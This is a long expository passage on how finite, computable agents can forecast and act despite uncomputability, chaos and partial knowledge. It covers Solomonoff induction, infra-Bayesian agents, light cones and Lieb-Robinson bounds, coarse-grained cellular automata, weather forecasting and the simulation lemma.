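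An agent can still have a useful guarantee for any collection of forecasters that it can list and run. Suppose it starts with 1,024 forecasters and gives each a weight of 1/1,024. The agent then loses at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than the best of them on any sequence, by the same derivation as for M. It has to spend the time to run all 1,024, and the guarantee doesn't cover methods outside the collection.

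### Approximations that need not agree

Solomonoff induction also depends on the choice of programming language. In some languages, the program for "ten 0s, then 1s forever" is shorter than the one for "0s forever", and M may then predict a 1 after ten 0s. The usual reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. A program can translate one language into another, so the two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor on any string, and each assigns probability one to their predictions converging.

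The usual reply to the complaint that M is not computable is that agents can use computable approximations. Critics argue that this reply and the appeal to the convergence theorem undermine each other. Putnam's argument implies that every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can exclude different sequences, and the convergence theorem then no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one agent gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

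Suppose one agent gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and half to the sequence 010101…, while another gives all its weight to fair coin tosses. After observing 0101010101, the first agent assigns a probability of about 99.95% to the next digit being 0. The second still assigns 50%, and will do so even after a million digits.

This seems a serious objection to the claim that Solomonoff induction gives all agents one objective starting point. It matters less to an agent that only wants to predict well. If the two agents exchange programs and each adds the other's forecaster to its own mixture, each agent's total loss will exceed the other's by at most a constant. Their probabilities also become compatible again, so the convergence theorem applies. Both mixtures will still exclude some computable sequences.

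### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Every forecaster in M's mixture assigns a probability to every digit, even if most of its predictions are useless. The repeated-digit example suggests a more natural kind of hypothesis, which predicts that each digit in an even position matches the one before it and makes no prediction about digits in odd positions.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions. For the repeated digits, the set contains every distribution under which the pairs match with certainty, whether the odd digits are all 0s, fair coin tosses or the digits of Ω. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of its distributions is also in it. An incomplete model can be true even if no program generates the world, and several can be true at once.

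An ordinary program can use hypotheses of this kind to predict the next digit, with a method called "sleeping experts". Suppose it starts with 1,000 equally weighted rules, one of which is "repeat the last digit at even positions, otherwise abstain". At each step, the program averages the forecasts it gets and treats the rules that abstain as if they agreed with the average. A rule that abstains therefore has the same loss as the program at that step, so the usual bound covers only the steps at which the rule made a forecast. If every even digit does repeat the one before it, the program loses at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits, on all the even digits together, and guesses at most nine of them wrong, whatever the odd digits are.

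Kosoy's main theorem also covers forecasts further ahead than the next digit, and models more general than rules that either predict or abstain. For example, an incomplete model may specify only that each of three outcomes has a probability of at least 0.1, as when a sensor gives a completely random reading 30% of the time. For any list of incomplete models, the theorem guarantees a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to any model on the list that contains the true distribution. In the example of the repeated digits, the forecaster's probability that the digits will match in the next pair, or in the pair a hundred places ahead, converges to 1. The theorem doesn't constrain the forecasts for the odd digits, and it holds even if those digits depend on the forecasts.

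The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose the forecaster kept giving a match a probability of 0.8. A gambler who trusts the model could buy tickets for 80p that pay £1 if the digits match. If the gambler started with £1 and staked half their money on each pair, they would have about £130,000 after 100 pairs, with no risk of loss if the model is true. Kosoy shows that prices can be set so that the gamblers together never make a net profit, which means none of them can grow rich without limit. The forecaster therefore has to move its probability for a match towards 1.

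The theorem is limited in practice because it does not give the time needed to calculate the forecasts and guarantees convergence only in the long run. Its measure of distance also gives less weight to events further in the future, so at any moment forecasts of the distant future may still be poor.

### From forecasting to acting

A forecaster can check each prediction against what happens, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. An agent that never opens a door may never discover that it is wrong about the room beyond. The loss bound for M applies to observations that do not depend on the learner's actions, so it does not guarantee good actions.

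Infra-Bayesianism extends incomplete models to agents that act. Diffractor (a pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy set out the approach in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent evaluates each plan by its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution that the agent's hypothesis allows, and chooses the plan with the highest value. The aim is to guarantee a minimum expected payoff however the unspecified part of the world behaves.

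*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the approach with a betting game. There are two yes/no questions, and each answer has an even chance of being yes. An opponent, who is good at predicting both the truth and the agent's answers, chooses which question to ask. The agent may refuse to bet. If it bets, it wins $1.10 when right and loses $1 when wrong, which looks like an average profit of 5 cents. But the opponent asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so its average result is

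(1/4 × $1.10) − (3/4 × $1) = −$0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every way the opponent might choose the question, and refuses to bet because betting could lose money on average. An ordinary Bayesian agent could also avoid the trap if one of its hypotheses were that the opponent predicts its answers. But that may require modeling an opponent more complex than the agent itself, which the infra-Bayesian agent does not need to do.

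An agent that plans for the worst case can miss profitable bets. Suppose someone sells tickets for £1 that pay £2.10 if the next odd digit is a 1. An agent whose only hypothesis is that the even digits repeat will refuse every ticket, because the hypothesis allows the odd digits to be all 0s. If the odd digits are fair coin tosses, the agent gives up an average of 5p per ticket. It can still bet confidently on the even digits, but it would need a more specific hypothesis about the odd ones to profit from them.

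Updating on evidence is also more complicated with sets of distributions. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two sets of rules applies.

| Coin and answer | Reward under "copy" rules | Reward under "reverse heads" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails, says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
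| Heads, says "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, says "tails" | 0 | 1 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.5. Saying what the coin shows guarantees only 0.25. Once the coin has landed heads, however, both answers have a worst-case payoff of 0, so the agent seems to have no reason to keep to its plan. It can stay consistent if it remembers the payoff each set of rules would have given had the coin landed tails. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore include these unrealised payoffs along with the probabilities.

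Later work has applied the approach to more kinds of ignorance. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the probability missing from M's predictions, which can be interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends or as ignorance about what comes next. The second interpretation represents this ignorance by the set of all distributions that give every event at least as much probability as M does. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that predict the consequences of only one recommended action in each situation and allow any reward and any next state after any other action. An agent with such a model can know that one route leads home without knowing anything about the other roads.

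*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than standard learning agents in the worst case. Infra-Bayesian agents are designed to optimise worst-case performance, so the result does not show that they would also earn more reward on average in an environment that is complicated but not hostile.

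## Modelling part of a world: finite regions and coarse descriptions

Kosoy's incomplete models predict only some observations, and a forecaster has to learn from data which models are true. An agent that already knows the law of its world can instead work out in advance which partial descriptions will stay correct. It can leave out everything beyond a certain region, or leave out some of the detail, and usually it does both.

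### Cutting out a region

One kind of one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. To find the colours of 10 adjacent cells after 100 steps, an agent needs the starting colours of 210 cells: the 10 themselves and 100 more on each side. It works out 208 cells for the first step, 206 for the second, and so on down to 10, making 10,900 updates in all. Finding the colours of W adjacent cells after t steps requires W + 2t starting cells and Wt + t(t − 1) updates.

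The 10,900 updates give the right colours for all ten cells even if the row is infinite and the cells beyond the 210 encode the answers to the halting problem. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that every undecidable question requires a hidden infinity, and a finite region followed for a finite time contains none.

Forecasting from a fixed set of observations is harder because the region an agent can forecast shrinks with each step. An observed block of W cells determines only W − 2t cells after t steps. An agent that sees 1,000 cells can forecast the middle 800 cells 100 steps ahead and the middle 200 cells 400 steps ahead, but it can't guarantee a forecast for any cell 500 steps ahead.

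Some rules let an agent predict more than W − 2t cells, the number it can count on whatever the rule. Suppose a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. White then spreads by one cell per step in each direction, and white cells stay white. An agent that sees ten cells, at least one of them white, can be certain that all ten will be white after nine steps and forever after, whatever lies outside.

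### Light cones

Physics has a similar limit because nothing travels faster than light. *Asymptotic Structure and Bondi-Metzner-Sachs group in General Relativity* (2018) notes that before relativity, physicists allowed forces to act instantaneously at any distance, so predicting a future event required the state of the entire universe. In relativity, the events that can influence a given event form its past light cone, and the state of a finite region of space can be enough to determine that event.

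The counterpart of the shrinking block is the domain of dependence. *Determinism and general relativity* (2020) defines the future domain of dependence of a slice of space as the set of events for which every possible path of influence, traced back into the past, crosses the slice. For a ball of radius R in flat space-time, the domain shrinks towards the centre at the speed of light and vanishes after a time R/c.

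Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so an exact prediction of a room one second ahead requires the present state of everything within about 300,000 km, which is most of the way to the Moon. The agent cannot get this information in time. If something 150,000 km away emits a flash now, the light will arrive in half a second, and no signal can warn the agent sooner unless earlier events made the flash predictable.

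Düztaş (2018), in *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future*, concludes that no observer can predict a future event with certainty, even if the laws are deterministic. *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, a paper about free will, uses the same reasoning to reject the common assumption that determinism allows perfect prediction. The exception is a closed universe small enough for light to have travelled all the way round. An observer's past light cone would then contain a complete earlier state of the world, and a deterministic law would fix everything after it. Nobody has found evidence that our universe is like this.

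This limit would apply equally to an agent with a halting oracle, so it has nothing to do with computability. It also limits only how certain the agent can be. Almost everything that reaches a room from 150,000 km away is sunlight, starlight and gravity, which are steady enough for the agent to assume that the next second will resemble the last.

### Speed limits inside materials

In many materials, influences travel far more slowly than light. In *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*, Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023) give the example of an orchestra, whose audience can ignore the speed of light because the music arrives at the speed of sound, about a millionth as fast. For quantum particles on a lattice, such as the electrons in a typical solid, they put the top speed of information between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light.

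Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved in 1972 that such a limit exists for lattices of quantum spins with short-range interactions. Let A(t) stand for a measurement at one site after a time t, and B for an action at another site L steps away at the start. The bound is

‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ e^(μ(vt − L)),

where the left-hand side measures how much the action can affect the measurement, v is the Lieb–Robinson velocity, and μ is a positive constant. In the cellular automaton, influence from outside the cone is exactly zero. Here a little leaks out, but it falls off exponentially with distance. Experimenters have observed the spreading cone in gases of cold atoms.

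Kliesch, Gogolin and Eisert (2013), in *Lieb-Robinson bounds and the simulation of time evolution of local observables*, state what this means for someone who simulates only part of a lattice. Suppose the edge of the simulated region is D steps from the site of interest, and the simulation ignores every interaction outside the region. In d dimensions, the resulting error is at most a constant times

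D^(d−1) e^(vt − D).

Once D is well above vt, each further step reduces the error by a factor of nearly 2.7. The formula does not depend on the size of the whole lattice, so the lattice can be infinite. The theorem also covers lattices exposed to a common type of noise.

An agent can use the bound to choose its region. According to *Classical simulation of short-time quantum dynamics* (2022), an error of ε requires a radius of about

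l = vt + ξ ln(C/ε),

where ξ and C are constants. If both are 1 and vt is 10 steps, an error of one in a thousand requires a radius of 17 steps and an error of one in a million requires 24. Accuracy is cheap in terms of distance.

Simulating a finite region exactly can take a lot of computing, because a simulation of n two-level particles handles about 2ⁿ numbers. On a chain, a region with a radius of 17 steps contains 35 particles and requires about 34 billion numbers, which a large computer can store. On a square lattice, a region with the same radius contains 613 particles and requires more than 10¹⁸⁴ numbers, which no computer could store.

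McDonough, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Lieb-Robinson bounds with exponential-in-volume tails*, reduced this cost by examining what leaks out of the cone. Most of it travels along thin, "noodle-shaped" paths, and effects that involve every particle in a large ball are much weaker than the older bound allowed. A program can therefore leave out most combinations of particles. The cost of their method is at most

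exp(O[(1 + vt)^(d−1) (vt + ln(1/ε))]).

For a fixed time, the amount of computation is now polynomial in 1/ε, whereas in two or more dimensions the older method needed an amount that grew faster than any polynomial. The new method's computation still grows exponentially with tᵈ, and McDonough and colleagues argue that this cannot be improved. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm for a quantum computer that would be much faster, with a number of operations roughly proportional to the region's volume multiplied by the time.

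The bounds have practical limits. At a thousandth of the speed of light, an influence crosses ten atoms in about ten femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁴ seconds) and a 30-centimetre bar in a microsecond. After that, the bound no longer rules out an influence on any part of the bar. The basic theorem assumes short-range interactions, although physicists have extended it to many forces that weaken gradually with distance. It also assumes that each site has finitely many distinguishable levels, and Kliesch and colleagues mention counterexamples for lattices whose sites have infinitely many.

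### What to assume about the outside

Real regional models therefore include an assumption about what lies outside the region. An engineer who predicts the temperature of a room for the next hour might assume that the air outdoors stays at 5 degrees, follows the local forecast, or varies randomly around that forecast. The assumption may be wrong, but it lets the engineer predict far beyond the time for which exact data about the room alone would be enough.

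The rule in which white spreads shows the effect of such an assumption. Suppose an agent sees a long block of black cells and treats each unseen cell as a fair coin toss. The last cell in the block will still be black after t steps only if the t nearest unseen cells are all black, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. The agent cannot be certain of the cell's colour, but it can give odds of 1,023 to 1 that the cell will be white after ten steps. If the whole row is in fact black, those odds are badly wrong. The agent's law is still correct, and the error comes entirely from its assumption about the unseen cells.

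A boundary often makes the assumption easier. A thick wall blocks sound, draughts and light, so the engineer needs only a few numbers about the outside, such as the temperature of the wall's outer face. This is one reason laboratories use sealed and shielded containers.

### Grouping states

An agent can describe a region without all its detail by sorting the detailed states into groups and recording only the current group. This is called coarse-graining. The description is useful for forecasting only if the current group determines the next one, or at least the probability of each possible next group.

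For a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance, there is an exact condition. Write p(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j. The groups obey a law of their own, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if for every pair of groups A and B the sum

Σ p(i, j), over all states j in B,

is the same for every state i in A. A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable.

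Consider a printer that may work, jam at the tray or jam at the roller, with these probabilities of change from one hour to the next:

| Now | Working next | Tray jam next | Roller jam next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Tray jam | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Roller jam | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

We can group the two jams together as "jammed". Either kind of jam leads to a working printer with probability 0.5, so the condition holds. A working printer jams with probability 0.1. From these two probabilities, an agent can work out that the printer will be jammed one-sixth of the time in the long run, without knowing anything about trays and rollers.

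Now suppose that roller jams clear with probability 0.2 instead. The chance of recovery then depends on the kind of jam, so "jammed" no longer has a law of its own. The printer's history also becomes informative, since a long jam is more likely to be a roller jam. The agent can split the group again, or use an average recovery rate and accept some error.

Even when the condition holds, the grouping is enough to answer only some questions. It leaves out where the jam is, which a technician needs to know when deciding which spare part to bring.

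In a deterministic world, the condition is that any two states in the same group move to the same group. The doubling map fails this test if we group its states into the left and right halves of the interval. The points 0.1 and 0.4 are both in the left half, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, on the left, and 0.4 moves to 0.8, on the right. But if the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the sequence of halves has the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. A grouping can therefore follow a simple probabilistic law even when the detailed law is deterministic.

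### Coarse versions of cellular automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact groupings in all 256 elementary automata, the one-dimensional automata with two colours and nearest-neighbour rules. There are 256 because a cell and its neighbours have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

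Their construction has three stages.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. Work out how a block changes over N steps by running the automaton on every possible starting pattern of 3N cells, which is as far as any influence on the block can reach in that time.
2. Assign the 2ᴺ possible patterns of a block to a smaller number of coarse colours.
3. Check that the next coarse colour of a block always depends only on the coarse colours of that block and its two neighbours.

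If the check succeeds, the coarse colours form a cellular automaton of their own. Colouring the blocks and then running the coarse automaton for t steps gives exactly the same result as running the original for Nt steps and then colouring the blocks. If the check fails, the researcher has to try another assignment or a larger block.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The coarse automaton was rule 128, the simple rule from earlier in which white always spreads.

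Checking the possible patterns shows that under rule 146 three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row, and those five only from seven in a row one step earlier. So three neighbouring cells are all black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 3 cells centred on them are all black at the start. To find out whether there will be three black cells in a row after a million steps, an agent only has to look for a run of 2,000,003 black cells at the start. It doesn't have to simulate the million steps, but it learns nothing about the rest of the pattern.

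Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. The researchers could not tell whether these rules have no coarse version or whether finding one would take larger blocks than their computers could handle.

The 240 rules include rule 110, which can imitate any computer program, but the coarse versions found for it are less impressive than this suggests. The version with blocks of six cells merges only two of the 64 patterns, and the one with blocks of 12 eliminates 1,131 of 4,096. A more drastic version records only whether a block of five cells contains the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so it can occur only at the start, and the coarse description never changes after the first step. An agent that predicts this description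 perfectly therefore learns almost nothing about the underlying cells.

They found a better example in a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other one-dimensional automaton. The published rule leaves some cases unspecified. If cells keep their colour in those cases, the automaton has a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes, and which correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. The positions of these structures are easy to predict, even though questions about the fine detail remain undecidable.

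The coarse versions lose two kinds of information. Some differences between patterns soon disappear, and an agent loses nothing in the long run by leaving them out. Other differences keep spreading through the fine pattern but never affect a coarse colour. In rule 146, changing one cell in a block that is not all black can alter a growing area of the fine pattern while the forecast of black blocks stays the same.

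Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on one lane, illustrates the loss. A car moves forward one cell if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. An exact coarse version groups the cells into blocks of two and records only how many cars each block contains. It shows where the jams are and how they move, but when a block contains one car, it doesn't show which cell the car is in.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that nearly every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The table for blocks of four cells in an elementary automaton contains 16,384 bits, but an eight-bit rule determines all of them, so the table must contain many regularities. Their experiments support this suggestion but do not prove it. The result is weaker than it sounds because much of the evidence concerns patterns that, like the one in rule 110, can never arise after the start. An agent needs a coarse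 version that keeps the features it cares about, and the experiments do not show that one usually exists.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that the only way to find such a system's state after n steps is to work through all n steps. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate a planet's position on a simple orbit a thousand years ahead without working through the years in between.

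Irreducibility affects only how much computation a prediction takes, because an irreducible automaton still has a computable law that a program can follow for n steps. Undecidable questions, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear, concern the whole future. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably for the limit of infinite time, but for an agent that only needs a forecast for a fixed date, the only issue is how much computation the forecast takes.

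Computational irreducibility is also hard to define precisely. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) states Wolfram's principle as the claim that simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take. Both "roughly" and "non-trivial" are open to interpretation. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) proposes a formal definition, under which a function f is irreducible if computing f(n) requires following approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). Proving that a particular system has no shortcut is difficult, so for most systems irreducibility remains a conjecture.

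An agent with a fast computer can often forecast even an irreducible world. Suppose the world takes one step per second and the agent's computer makes a billion cell updates per second. In one dimension, forecasting a single cell t steps ahead takes t² updates. If the agent knows the states of the starting cells, it can finish the forecast before the event for any t up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. In three dimensions, where each cell depends on the cube of cells around it, the forecast takes about 2t⁴ updates and the limit falls to 13 minutes.

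The agent has no such advantage over a world whose steps are as fast as its own computer's. A simulation of every atom in a room would be far slower than the room, so the agent has to use coarse descriptions. *Prediction* (2010) discusses the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, and argues that physics works because physicists ask for approximate answers. Much of this success comes from averaging over many molecules. If they move independently, the number in a litre of air fluctuates by only about six parts in a trillion.

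Some quantum systems may take too much computation to predict, in a way that matters to an agent. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, an essay on the California Institute of Technology blog Quantum Frontiers, considers whether AI systems on ordinary computers could learn to predict everything in nature. Quantum devices can already produce random outputs that no ordinary computer could imitate in a reasonable time, but the essay argues that these contain no checkable pattern, so there is nothing to predict. A more serious obstacle would be a quantity that a quantum computer can calculate efficiently and an experiment can verify, but that is hard for ordinary computers to calculate in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Training data might not help with such a quantity. Google has demonstrated one candidate on a quantum device, and it is unknown how common such quantities are outside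 laboratories. They would still be computable, and an agent with a quantum computer could predict them.

### Weather forecasting

Forecasters predict the weather every day with finite programs, even though it combines most of these difficulties. The equations for air and water vapour describe a continuum, the atmosphere is chaotic, and a storm in one region depends on conditions thousands of kilometres away.

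The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into 137 layers of cells about 9 km wide, or roughly 900 million cells. Each cell has a single value for each of temperature, humidity and wind. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a cell, so the program estimates their average effect from the cell values. This grouping does not meet the exact condition for a coarse law, because two atmospheres with the same cell averages can develop differently. Forecasters accept the resulting error and try to measure it.

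Weather forecasters use an ensemble of forecasts to estimate how much the detail omitted from their models matters. ECMWF runs 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states and randomly varies the estimated effects of small-scale processes. If 30 of the 51 forecasts have rain in Paris on Saturday, the estimated chance of rain is about 59%. The more the forecasts differ, the more the omitted detail may matter that day.

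Regional weather forecasts combine both kinds of partial model, since they cover a finite region and describe it coarsely. A national weather service may use cells one or two kilometres wide over its own country and take the conditions at the edges from a global forecast. A weather system that moves at 100 km per hour covers 2,400 km in a day, so after a day or two much of the weather inside the region depends on those edge conditions.

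A common test of weather forecasts compares the predicted pattern of pressure systems about five kilometres up with the actual pattern. Forecasters usually consider a forecast useful as long as its departures from the seasonal average have at least a 60% correlation with the actual departures. By this standard, ECMWF's physical model is useful for around ten days in the northern hemisphere. Forecasts of local rain stop being useful much sooner, while an ensemble of forecasts can give useful probabilities for some large-scale features for up to two weeks.

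Since February 2025, ECMWF has also issued daily forecasts from a learned model, which it trained on several decades of past weather without supplying the equations of motion. At launch, it reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. If errors double about every two days, reducing the error by 20% extends the forecast by about 15 hours. ECMWF added a learned ensemble that July. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in *Nature* in 2025, produces 15-day ensembles and was more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures in a test on the weather of 2019.

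ECMWF's learned model beats the physical model on many measures despite using coarser cells, about 30 km wide. This is good evidence that much of the finer detail is unnecessary for those measures. But both the training data and the starting state of each forecast come from systems that combine observations with a physical model, so the result is not evidence that an agent can do without physics.

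Better models will not extend these forecasts indefinitely. The horizon formula for chaotic systems implies that each extra day requires a large gain in precision. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales, so no improvement in measurement would take forecasts beyond a few weeks. A 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the limit for mid-latitude weather at about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this estimate by adjusting the starting states of a learned model until its forecasts were skilful for more than 30 days. They used the later weather to find the adjustments, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The learned model may also underestimate how fast small errors grow.

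### When the omitted detail takes over

Some evidence supports that suspicion. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small starting errors grow far too slowly in a leading learned model. This hardly matters for a five-day forecast, because today's measurement errors are much larger. But the slow growth would mislead an agent that used the model to estimate how much it could gain from better instruments.

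Coarse descriptions also fail when something amplifies a detail they omit. A gram of a radioactive material warms its container at a steady rate, which an agent can predict without following individual atoms. A Geiger counter beside the same material turns the decay of one atom into an audible click. If the counter is connected to a lamp, the lamp's state depends on individual decays, which a description in terms of heat leaves out. States that the agent could group together when predicting temperature can now lead to different groups.

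Computers are designed so that small details can have large effects. The average charge across a memory chip is almost useless for predicting what the computer will do next, while changing one bit can decide whether it sends a payment. Small details can also have large effects in living things, where changing a single letter of DNA can cause a disease. To predict a computer or an organism, an agent must find out which details have large effects and include them in its model, though it may be able to ignore the rest.

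Rare events cause a different problem, because there may be too few examples to show that a detail matters. An event with a 1% chance will be missing from all 51 members of an ensemble about 60% of the time, even if the model is perfect. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the stronger tropical cyclones from the training data of a learned weather model, then tested it on the strongest ones. The model consistently predicted storms weaker than the real ones. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model predicted that basin's strong cyclones better than when they were removed everywhere, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

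The physical model has an advantage here, since the equations of motion also hold for storms that nobody has seen. But its grid can miss a tornado a few hundred metres wide, because the program records only average winds for each 9 km cell. Forecasters therefore look for large-scale conditions in which tornadoes are likely, such as warm, moist air below strong winds that change with height, and then run finer models over the area at risk.

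## How accurate a model must be to support a decision

A forecast that is slightly wrong about the wind may be good enough for a farmer choosing a day to cut hay, but not for a crew lifting a roof into place with a crane. The fourth step of the argument against the digital agent, that good decisions require exact emulation, does not account for such differences. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to obtain rewards, have proved theorems about how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate model.

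### Discounting and the planning horizon

At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result is. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the expected total

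r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

which can be at most 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10.

Discounting can represent risk as well as impatience. If there is a 10% chance after each step that no more rewards will follow, an agent that cares equally about all its rewards should plan as if its discount factor γ were 0.9.

The rewards from step T onwards are worth at most

γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ).

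For γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100, and the rewards from step 459 onwards are worth at most just under 1. An agent that can tolerate a loss of 1 can therefore stop planning there. Ignoring the later rewards lowers the estimated value of every policy by between 0 and 1, so the policy that looks best over the first 459 steps is at most 1 worse than the best policy overall. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 adds only 229 steps.

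Undecidable questions always involve a hidden infinity, and discounting removes the infinity of time by making all but a finite stretch of it negligible. An agent with γ = 0.99 that bets every second on the lamp that lights up for halting programs needs only the lamp's first 459 states to come within 1 of the best possible result. Finding those states may be easy or very hard, depending on which programs come first on the list.

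### The simulation lemma

Suppose that an agent's model has the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. We can measure the error by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any set of next states. Let ε be an upper limit on this error for every state and action. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, states that the value of any policy in the model differs from its value in the world by at most

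γε/(1 − γ)².

To see why, suppose the world and the model run side by side from the same state. We can match their random choices so that, at each step until they separate, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they have separated after t steps is then at most tε. After that, their rewards may differ by up to 1 per step. The expected difference in total discounted reward is therefore at most ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which equals the bound. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10.

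For large t, tε exceeds 1, which no probability can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ and obtain the bound

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

No smaller bound is possible, as the following example shows. The world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a chance of ε per step of falling into a state that gives no reward. The two bounds compare as follows when ε is 0.001.

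| Discount factor γ | Maximum value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

A model that is almost perfect for an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 gives hardly any guarantee to one with γ = 0.9999. As a rule of thumb, the model's error ε has to be small compared with 1 − γ.

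An agent usually wants to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. If it chooses the policy that is best in its model, the model may overestimate the value of that policy and underestimate the value of the one that is really best. Each error is at most the bound, so the loss is at most twice the bound, or 0.18 out of 10 in the example with γ = 0.9.

The lemma refutes step 4 for a large class of worlds. Suppose a world has finitely many states and its transition probabilities are non-computable reals, like the bias of the coin that encodes the halting problem. Rounding the probabilities finely enough gives a model that a program can run, and the agent loses at most 0.18 by using it. A world with continuum-many states also needs coarse-graining, which adds its own error. This error is small if the states in each group have similar rewards and futures.

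### Near-optimal choice

Two options may have exactly equal values, and no program can decide in general whether two computable reals are equal. If the options are tied, a program that calculates until one is clearly ahead will never finish, even though either would do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, identify such ties as the reason an optimal policy can be non-computable even in a computable world.

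The difficulty disappears if the agent accepts a small loss. To lose at most 0.1 on a single choice, it can calculate each option's value to within 0.05 and choose the higher estimate. If the true values are 7.30 and 7.31, it may choose the worse option and lose 0.01. An agent that chooses again at every step needs finer estimates because its losses add up. With γ = 0.9, calculating each value to within 0.005 keeps the total loss within 0.1.

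Leike and Hutter prove that a program can follow a policy within any chosen tolerance of optimal if it can compute the world's probabilities and the discount factors. They assume finitely many actions and observations, and their proof uses the same kind of cut-off as the horizon bound.

A tolerance does not help every agent. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that plans using a mixture of all programs, much as Solomonoff induction uses such a mixture to predict. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can carry it out. If one could, a computable world could run a copy of AIXI, give the agent no reward while it did what the copy did, and give it the full reward forever once it did anything else. AIXI would never do anything else, even though it would learn that its own policy earned nothing there and its mixture would give a fixed weight to this world and its reward.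 This is a contradiction, because AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For some choices of programming language, even a near-optimal version of AIXI would have to solve the halting problem, because no program can compute the mixture's probabilities.

Even a computable choice can take too long to compute. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories of 459 steps. An agent can avoid listing them if its model has a modest number of fully visible states, because standard algorithms then find the best policy quickly.

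### The halting button

Suppose an agent must press a button now or never, and the button gives a reward of 1 when a certain program P stops. For an agent with discount factor γ, pressing is worth γᵀ if P stops at step T, and 0 if P never stops. When γ = 1/2, this value is the number x_P from the proof that no program can decide whether two computable reals are equal. For other values of γ, whether pressing is worth 0 is also undecidable.

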